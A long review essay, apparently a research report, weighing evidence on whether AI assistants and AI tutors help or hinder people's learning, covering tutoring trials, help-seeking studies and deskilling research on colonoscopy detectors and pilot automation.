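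|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

But the price did not clearly change how often people asked for help. People varied so much that even a doubling of requests could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues call the difference significant on a one-sided test with a threshold of .10, but the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about .14. People with cheap help improved less than people with no help, but that difference is also significant only by the lenient standard. By subtraction from the published totals, 33 of the 82 people who had the help button never pressed it.

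The clearest difference is in speed. In the final round, people who earlier had easy access to answers took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had no help, a statistically significant difference. All three groups were about equally accurate. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that easy access to answers slowed the development of the skill, but it doesn't establish that making more requests was the reason. It also cannot test the advice to ask for explanations, because the button gave only answers.

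Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on a different result. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no detectable difference. That fits the idea that trying on one's own first matters more than avoiding help altogether. But participants chose when to ask for help, so patience could explain both the longer wait and the greater improvement. Wu and colleagues call the finding an association, and its 95% interval barely excludes zero.

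### Thinking aloud

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined what people write to an assistant. Participants solved the end of a board game with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then solved similar positions alone. The assistant had access to the best next move and would reveal it on request. The researchers labelled each message, mainly to distinguish thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three") from asking for a solution ("What should I do now?").

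They first found that people who played well alone had done more thinking aloud, in a study of 139 people playing Connect Four. They then tested the pattern on 111 people playing Othello, in which players capture each other's discs. Correlations run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Share of messages | Correlation with score when the AI was available | Correlation with score alone |
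|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Anyone who judged these players by the assisted round would have recommended asking for solutions, the habit that went with worse play later.

One conversation suggests how thinking aloud could help. A player proposed a square because it would capture the most discs, and the assistant warned that this would expose a corner. The player disagreed and turned out not to know that diagonal captures count. The assistant could correct this mistake only because the player had explained the reasoning behind the move.

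People who think aloud may also be paying more attention. Those who study the board closely have more to say about it and might play better later regardless of what they write. Li and colleagues raise this possibility. The relationship remained after they adjusted for the quality of each player's first move, made before the assistant was available, the player's confidence in that move, and self-rated skill. But these measures barely predicted unaided play even among people who never had the AI, so adjusting for them does little to rule out this explanation.

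The Othello study also had 100 people play without AI. On the positions that everyone played alone, people who had used AI earlier averaged 0.25 more discs out of 64 than this group, with an interval from −0.58 to +1.09. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found losses. Players who often asked for solutions did worse than other AI users, but not reliably worse than the group without AI. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did better than the group without AI, by 1.78 discs, but this again compares a self-selected part of one group with the whole of another.

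Li and colleagues found in an experiment that how people phrase a request affects the help they get. They rewrote real messages and sent them to the assistant again, with the same board and conversation history. The assistant gave more direct answers when a message became a direct request for the next move, and described the position more when it became a question about the previous move. The experiment did not test whether different help would have changed what the players learned.

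### Years of practice

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, but people build skill over years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI use might produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

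Yao compared users who had appeared in the finals of major contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person with those who had not. Among non-finalists, users whose habits were one SD more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release. The average gain across all users was 300 points. Among finalists, Yao detected no link between AI-like habits and rating gains. In Yao's interpretation, qualifying rounds without AI keep out people who let AI replace their practice, so finalists who use it mostly also do the work themselves.

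This interpretation depends on the habits being a sign of AI use, and some of Yao's own checks cast doubt on that. Users who joined after AI coding tools appeared showed more AI-like habits than long-standing users, but users who joined shortly before the tools appeared showed the same habits at the same stage of their careers. The gap between those who joined after the tools appeared and long-standing users was also near zero on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to give a correct answer, and largest on fairly hard ones.

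The contrast between finalists and others is also fragile. Yao could measure habits only for people who kept practising, and a larger share of finalists than of others counted as having stopped (43% against 34%). Under a looser standard for who had kept practising, AI-like habits were associated with smaller gains among finalists too. Yao calls the contrast suggestive, and it is too weak to show that the same use of AI harms some programmers but not others.

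### How common are direct requests?

The evidence against relying on answers is stronger than the evidence for asking for explanations. Two studies, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Shen and Tamkin, randomised access to assistants that readily gave answers, and people with access did worse soon afterwards. The evidence for explanations comes mostly from people who chose to ask for them, rather than people assigned to do so. The Turkish trial came closest to a randomised comparison. Students whose AI gave hints avoided the exam loss, but that AI also had the teachers' solutions, so the hints alone may not explain the result.

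If asking for answers does harm learning, it matters how often students do it. In April 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of 574,740 conversations between university students and Claude. According to Peters (2025), in *Empowering Educators*, Anthropic sorted the conversations into four categories, based on whether they were direct or collaborative and whether they were about solving problems or producing work such as essays. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that each category made up 23% to 29% of conversations, and that the two direct categories together made up 47%. Fan adds that the kinds of thinking students most often handed over were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%).

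These figures describe conversations with one company's assistant, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. The figures also don't measure how much of the thinking the student did. A student who asks directly for an answer may have spent an hour on the problem and want to check the result, while in a collaborative conversation the AI may still do most of the thinking. The Decoder gives the example of step-by-step explanations of probability problems, which a student can follow without working out any of the steps.

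## Do AI systems built to tutor produce learning?

People who build AI tutors often measure them against a claim from 1984. Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. That puts the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of the class. No school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to get the same result more cheaply. He called this the "2 sigma problem", after the symbol for a standard deviation.

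The figure came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Children in grades 4, 5 and 8 studied probability or map-making for about three weeks. One group had ordinary lessons. A second also learned in a class, but took regular short tests and corrected their mistakes before moving on, a method called mastery learning. A third had tutors as well as the tests and corrections. Mastery learning alone produced a gain of about one SD, so the tutors may have added only about one more. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who reviewed this research in 2011, noted that the tutored children also had to score 90% on each short test before moving on, compared with 80% in the mastery class. The final tests also covered only what the children had just studied, and large effects are much easier to get on such tests than on broad ones.

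Later reviews found smaller effects. VanLehn's put human tutoring at about 0.8 SD. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that reviews of randomised trials put the average tutoring programme at about 0.3 SD. An effect of that size moves an average student to about the 62nd percentile. This still makes tutoring one of the most effective things schools have tried, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year. An effect of 0.3 SD is a more realistic standard for an AI tutor than Bloom's figure, which is still cited. The website Live in the Future, for example, credits private tutors with about two SDs when it compares their cost with that of AI.

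### How a tutor differs from an assistant

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys 88 papers on tutors that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It describes a good tutor as one that often withholds the answer and instead asks a guiding question or points to a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase a conversation in which a student had entered 48 in a geometry exercise. The tutor asked how the student got 48, and the student said they had multiplied 6 by 8. The tutor replied that this gave the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle.

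Only 20 of the 88 papers describe a tutor that keeps an estimate of what the student knows, and 14 of those tutors use the estimate to decide what to do next. Just 34 papers report any result for the learner, such as a later answer or a test score. Many more assess whether the tutor's messages look like good teaching.

Holding back answers doesn't guarantee that students will think. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons, makes an AI tutor called Khanmigo. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), its staff describe a change to the tutor's instructions that made it give away final answers about 85% less often. Students' mental engagement fell, apparently because more of them passively asked for the answer. Similarly, the guarded tutor in the Turkish trial prevented a loss on the exam but didn't produce a gain.

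### A human tutor with AI drafts

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor in mathematics lessons at five UK secondary schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform that the schools already used, and LearnLM is a model that Google trained for teaching. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got the first question of a unit wrong. At random, 91 students were assigned to get a pre-written hint about the mistake, and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. Each chat was then randomly assigned to have either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM drafting the messages.

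One of 17 qualified teachers read each message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The teachers sent 74% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. They most often stepped in because of pace, when LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience. The trial therefore compares a teacher working alone with a teacher working from AI drafts. Students using LearnLM without a teacher might have learned less, since nobody would have removed the questions most likely to make them give up.

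| Help after the first mistake | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM drafts, human tutor approves | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The first column mostly measures whether the chat led students to the answer. Human tutors beat hints by 26 points in that column, but by less than 5 on the next unit. The last column is the best measure of learning because students met a new topic before getting any help with it. Each unit built directly on the one before, so the last column measures near transfer.

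The lead of 5.5 points over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM team put the probability that the AI drafts helped at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves a fair chance that they made no useful difference. The team is almost certain that the drafts beat hints, but is probably overconfident. The interval for the hint group is about as narrow as it would be if 2,400 different students had each given one answer, but all the answers came from 91 students. The makers of the model and the platform also ran the trial, so an independent repeat would be useful.

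### AI tutors on their own

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors working without a supervisor. The researchers work at Handshake AI, part of a company that runs a careers platform for students, and recruited 2,383 adults through that platform. Participants took a 27-question test in the style of the GRE, the American admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE, before taking a second test with new questions. Thirteen general-purpose AI systems served as tutors. Each received the student's first test, planned a lesson around the mistakes, wrote practice problems and taught by chat.

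People with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and people with human tutors gained 7.0 more, after adjusting for starting scores. Each difference is less than two extra correct answers. The differences are about 0.3 and 0.35 standard deviations of the first-test scores.

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring are statistically equivalent. A study can fail to find a difference just because it is small, as at Bank Street, so they tested for equivalence directly. They set a margin of 4.1 points either way and checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell inside it. The AI tutors were 0.6 points behind, with an interval from −2.2 to +1.0, which is within the margin. The margin is generous, because an AI tutor that delivered less than half of the human tutors' 7-point benefit could still fall within it. But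 the interval supports a stronger claim, that the AI tutors delivered at least about two-thirds of that benefit.

However, the interval is less reliable than the number of participants suggests. Only 140 of the sessions had a human tutor, and the same few tutors taught many of them. On verbal questions alone, students with human tutors came out 2.2 points ahead, and the test did not establish equivalence. One of Northcutt and colleagues' checks, which ignored starting scores, did not establish equivalence for either type of question.

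The trial also had no group that spent the hour only on GRE problems. People with AI tutors worked on practice problems as well as chatting, so practice alone might have produced much of the gain. The comparison of AI tutors with each other hints at this. The cheapest cost 7 cents a session and the most expensive about $21, yet Northcutt and colleagues detected no difference in how much people learned from the 12 tutors they could compare across both types of question.

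Everyone took the second test on the same day, and each question matched one on the first test in subtopic, format and difficulty. These GRE sections are called "quantitative reasoning" and "verbal reasoning", but the tutors had seen which kinds of question each person got wrong and could teach those specific kinds.

### One physics lesson at Harvard

By far the largest effect comes from a physics course at Harvard. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class, where students worked on problems instead of listening to a lecture. A random draw decided which lesson each student had first. According to Oreopoulos and Low, a test immediately after each lesson showed that students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson. Live in the Future reports that 194 students took part,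 the advantage was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the AI lesson took 49 minutes, compared with 60 for the class.

Active classes are a demanding comparison, and differences between students can't explain the result because every student had both kinds of lesson. But Kestin and colleagues built the tutor for this course, and the students used it at home. Some of the benefit may come from well-prepared materials and from working at one's own pace, which students could also get from a good interactive textbook. Like the experiments behind Bloom's figure, the trial involved brief teaching on a new topic and a test of exactly that topic. It shows that a carefully made AI tutor can teach a lesson very well, but not that a year of such lessons would put students one SD ahead.

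### Extra lessons in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) is a World Bank evaluation of an after-school programme that the Bank helped to run. First-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept them on task and gave them starting prompts that told the AI to act as a tutor.

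The researchers offered places by lottery to 657 of the 1,328 students who had signed up. On a test at the end, students with places scored 0.31 SD higher than the others overall and 0.24 SD higher in English. The overall figure is less relevant here because the test also asked about AI and computers, which the other students hadn't been using after school. The school's own English exam is a better measure because it covered the whole year and the programme's staff did not write it. Students with places scored 0.21 SD higher on that exam.

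This gain is relative to students who had no extra lessons. Students with places could get up to 18 more hours of English, with a teacher in the room, and attended about 72% of the sessions. The same hours with a teacher and a good workbook would presumably have helped too. The trial is therefore evidence for the whole programme, which may be what matters to a ministry with too few teachers, but it can't isolate the AI's contribution.

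Many students also missed the final test. About 64% of those with places took it, compared with 50% of the others, so the groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit under pessimistic assumptions about how much this mattered. The same problem affects *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of the AI tutor Medly for GCSE science, which students in England study up to age 16. Students with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual, but 31% of the 929 students had dropped out by the final test, more of them from the comparison group.

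De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of the programme would produce a gain of 2.2 SD, slightly more than Bloom's figure. They multiplied 0.031 SD per session by 72 sessions. This assumes that later sessions would teach as much, on average, as the first twelve did, which nobody has tested.

### Feedback on a student's own attempt

Most of these trials compare a tutor with something else, so they can't show which kind of help works. Two others varied the help itself. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 329 students to receive AI feedback that gave directions, only prompted them to reflect on their work, or did both. The odds that a student revised were about three times as high with directions as with reflective prompts alone. Feedback that did both had the highest revision rate, 27.5%. Beginners who get only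 questions from a tutor may not know what to do with them.

Fan counts this trial among those showing that the type of AI help affects unassisted ability, but the only outcome Fan reports is revision. A student can change a sentence as directed without learning why the change is better.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a skill. The researchers recruited 968 American adults to comfort someone in distress, such as a person who had just lost a job. An AI played that person in three text conversations of about four minutes each. Some participants got no feedback between conversations. Others watched two videos lasting a minute and a half in total, received comments from an AI coach on what they had written, or had both.

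People with the AI coach improved on all six behaviours the researchers measured. For example, they asked more questions that invited the other person to continue (by 0.59 SD) and gave less unwanted advice (by 0.57 SD). About 22% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who saw only the videos and 3% of those with no feedback.

The group without feedback had the same conversations and therefore the same practice, so the gain must come from the feedback. But the coach taught principles closely related to the behaviours that the researchers scored, another AI did the scoring, and the later conversations came minutes after the coaching. Kumar and colleagues also asked independent people to choose between pairs of conversations, and these people's preferences agreed with the scores. It is unknown whether participants were better at comforting a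 friend a month later. No one in the trial was given replies written by AI, so it can't show that coaching teaches more than supplying answers.

### Two years with Khanmigo

In the trials above, students who took part generally had to use the AI or received its help automatically. Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when a tutor is available but students have to ask for help. They ran a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from autumn 2024 to spring 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two grades to use Khan Academy exercises in these sessions, with the AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included other practice software. Khan Academy supplied the tutor and usage data but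 did not design or run the trial.

Assignment to Khan Academy raised scores on the district's termly mathematics test by about 0.06 SD over a school year (95% interval about −0.01 to +0.13). The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, though the difference between years could be due to chance.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a figure of 0.14 SD, which he describes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* as the effect of a full year of active participation. Students left the sessions once they caught up, so this figure adjusts the second-year result for the time they were no longer attending. It is too high if students kept benefiting from the sessions after they left, because the adjustment assumes they did not.

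Even 0.14 is well below most of the other results, but the comparisons and tests were very different:

| Trial | Gain over | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | An active class | Same lesson, straight afterwards | +0.73 to +1.3 SD |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | Usual revision | GCSE science | +0.33 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Unrelated videos | Matched GRE questions, same day | +0.3 SD |
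| Northcutt and colleagues | A human tutor | Matched GRE questions, same day | −0.6 points |
| De Simone and colleagues | No extra lessons | School English exam | +0.21 SD |
| The LearnLM team | A human tutor without AI drafts | First question of next unit | +5.5 points |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial sessions | District mathematics test | +0.06 SD |

The Tennessee students were compared with others who got the same amount of time in small groups, and they took a broad test that wasn't designed around the tutor. Khan Academy uses scores from that test to choose each student's exercises, however, so the state's separate exam will be a useful check when its results are ready. Field experiments with older mathematics software usually find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The gain of 0.06 SD is therefore ordinary for this kind of trial, and it cost about $15 per student per year.

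But the AI may have had little to do with it. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised. Even in exercise sessions where they made a mistake, the typical student messaged Khanmigo only 17% of the time. Most messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and 9% were off-task, such as requests for jokes or raps.

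Each hour of practice produced about as much learning as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI. Students who mastered more skills improved more, but once Oreopoulos and Low controlled for the number of skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. Students chose how much to chat, so this doesn't prove that the tutor was useless. Still, the most likely explanation is that exercises at the right level produced most of the learning, in which case the trial provides very little evidence about how much students learn from talking to an AI tutor.

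### When students don't ask for help

Other schools have also had trouble getting students to use AI tutors. According to LA School Report, Stanford researchers found that students used an AI tutoring programme for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though their schools expected two 30-minute sessions. K-12 Dive reports that Indiana's education department also saw lower use than schools had requested in a pilot at 112 schools, partly because of a rushed launch and late training. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a trial in which students drafted study materials, those who could choose whether to ask for AI help did not ask for it on 99% of their drafts.

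Low use shrinks the average effect of offering a tutor. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.3 SD among students who use it for an hour a week, and the benefit is proportional to time spent. Students who use it for five minutes a week would then gain 0.025 SD. A simple trial would need about 25,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, compared with about 175 for a gain of 0.3 SD. Low use would also make harm harder to detect, so a result near zero in an ordinary school is weak evidence about how the tutor affects people who rely on it.

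Looking only at heavy users doesn't solve this, because students choose how much to use the tutor. The largest effects reported for educational software often come from the small minority of students who use it heavily.

Making a tutor more prominent may not be enough to increase learning. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically on the exercise page, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take part throughout practice. On a different platform, used for reading, researchers assigned human tutors to encourage children to use the software. The children used it more but did not learn measurably more.

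A more direct approach is to require students to consult the tutor after a mistake. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried this in a small companion experiment with one class in the same Tennessee district. They randomised both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but on a short test a week later, the estimated benefit was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

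## Do skilled people lose abilities they hand to AI?

Most people in the trials so far were learning something new. Even Shen and Tamkin's professional developers were beginners with the library they had to use, so their low quiz scores show that they failed to learn a new skill. To show that people lose skills they already have, researchers have to test skilled people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who kept working without it.

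Most studies of atrophy lack a comparison group that never used the AI. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that people who don't use the AI also change, through practice and experience. Suppose a doctor working without AI spots a disease in 30% of patients, both before and after a year of using it. If colleagues who never had the AI rose from 30% to 34% that year, using it may have left the doctor 4 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. If those colleagues fell to 26%, the AI may have helped the doctor maintain their skill.

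A drop in performance when a tool is taken away is not evidence that the user's skill has atrophied. A driver who gets lost when the satnav fails may be no worse at finding the way than before buying it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the immediate gap between performance with and without a tool the "tool-removal cost" and warns that it does not measure lost skill.

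### Colonoscopies in Poland

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence of skill loss in medicine. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covers four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

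In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It doesn't explain its marks or answer questions, so the study concerns visual search more than reasoning. As part of a separate trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

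The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 points. The true fall could therefore be anywhere from about 1.6 points, which would hardly matter, to 10.5 points, more than a third of the original rate.

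Even this range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats every colonoscopy as independent when only 19 doctors performed them. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them examined by the women. The falls were also largest at the two centres with the highest earlier rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these falls may partly be high rates returning towards the average.

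### What else changed that winter

Doctors and centres were not randomly assigned to get the detector, and every centre got it. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could therefore have lowered the detection rate. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

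In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors might have missed more growths because they were busier and more tired. This explanation is weaker than the study's numbers make it look, because they cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. The extra ones partly filled time previously spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen nearly as much.

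A change in the patients is a harder explanation to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the second group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. The group was also slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection. Adjusting for sex and for being over 60 left the result almost unchanged. But the records lacked the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases, so the researchers could not fully check whether people from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas.

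In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the detector switched on. That was below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI, even though randomised trials suggest that such detectors raise the rate by about 8 percentage points. If patients had fewer adenomas that winter, or doctors were rushed, the rates with and without the detector would both have been low, as they were. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation that fits the data. They suspect that AI made the doctors' unaided work worse, and that earlier trials exaggerated the detectors' benefit by comparing them with doctors who had already lost some skill.

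A group of centres without the detector would have helped to decide between them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of American veterans' hospitals that included such a group. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 hospitals that received detectors and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. Because the researchers measured detection while the AI was available, their study can't show whether anyone lost skill. The same design could show this if every hospital did some colonoscopies without AI.

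Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change within a few months, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the fall. But by the same argument, AI is equally unlikely to have eroded their skills in that time. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

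The amount of practice supports Osmani. Skills atrophy from disuse, but these doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. If the fall was real, a change in how they looked for adenomas is a more plausible cause than lack of practice.

In a letter to the journal that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who trust a detector to spot growths might spend less effort watching each frame and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals also keep up the doctors' unaided skills. The study has no data on how thoroughly or how long the doctors looked, so this remains a guess. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating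 and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Have other hospitals seen the same fall?

The closest follow-up so far comes from Norway. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detector, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The Norwegian measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

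| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. The experienced doctors' rate was 1.1 points lower, with a margin of error of 3.8 points by the formula above, so the result counts against a loss of 6 points but not against one of 3 or 4. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain nearly disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors, because the three with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

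These results are only partly reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the detector than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they haven't handed over. The less experienced doctors took part for around two years on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. There was no group without AI to compare them with.

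In a longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), one hospital put AI adenoma detectors in half of its examination rooms for three years. The researchers compared 4,712 colonoscopies from rooms with and without AI, matched so that the patients were similar. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, and the researchers acknowledge in *Reply to Henry and East* that this makes the direct effect of AI hard to separate from any skill it taught. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the research team included people who had developed the detector.

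Neither later study found the fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported, although neither could have ruled out a modest loss. It may matter that the Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using the AI.

### Attention while the tool is on

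A doctor may look less carefully because an AI detector is on, which can harm patients even if the doctor has lost no ability. In an eye-tracking study that both Budzyń and colleagues and their critics cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the detector was on, and the doctors more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp.

*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* looked for alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. In 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, doctors using a detector found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without the detector, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. A drop that sets in during the day and is gone by the next morning isn't a loss of skill, whatever the cause.

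Detectors might also draw doctors' attention to the wrong things. Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the detector distracts doctors with tiny, harmless growths. Okumura and colleagues reply that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for a detector to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. Their reply is plausible, but it implies that matched patients can still differ, which is a problem for every study in this group.

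The Polish result could reflect either kind of loss. The detector was off, but doctors who had spent the previous day waiting for it to mark the screen may have kept waiting. A reminder might correct that habit, while doctors who could no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by warning doctors before an unaided session that they will have no help and that someone will check their work. If detection recovers at once, the doctors still have the skill.

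### What pilots lost

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Trattner cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that flying skills pilots rarely practise get worse in the automated cockpit. The decline was especially clear in mental skills such as navigating and remembering procedures. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors also cite a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

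A pilot can keep a feel for the controls by landing regularly, but landing gives little practice at working out the aircraft's position, which a computer normally does. The American rule on recent takeoffs and landings therefore protects handling skills better than navigation skills.

This gives some reason to take atrophy seriously when people work with AI assistants, which can take over the thinking and leave the person to type and click. It also suggests measuring the parts of a job separately, since a single overall score could hide a decline in the part the tool took over. But the pilots are a poor match for the Polish doctors, because the pilots had gone without practice in the skills that faded, while the doctors still worked unaided on many days.

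### Repeated use of AI for judgement

Research on chatbots is more relevant to the fear that AI erodes reasoning. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. At each of three stages over four weeks, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed those items with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, searched the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

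Accuracy rose by an average of 21% while people had the chatbot's help. Their accuracy on the new items afterwards fell by 15.3% between the first week and the fourth. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may eventually weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. As Trattner notes, no group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with a month-long study could have caused the fall.

The first judgements at each stage are also evidence against a loss of skill. People made them before the chatbot had said anything, and their accuracy did not change significantly over the four weeks. Someone who had become worse at spotting fake news should have done worse on these too. A fall that appears only after the conversation looks more like tiredness or an effect of having just been argued with. With so few people and items, though, a small decline in the first judgements could have gone unnoticed.

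In *Learning with AI assistance* (2024), Karny and colleagues tested people on a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation. Trattner reports that AI help improved participants' decisions while they had it. Karny and colleagues detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after the help ended.

People can also pick up the AI's mistakes, a risk Greengrass calls mis-skilling. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. When the trainees later worked alone, they repeated the bias but were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right. An average over all cases could have hidden both changes.

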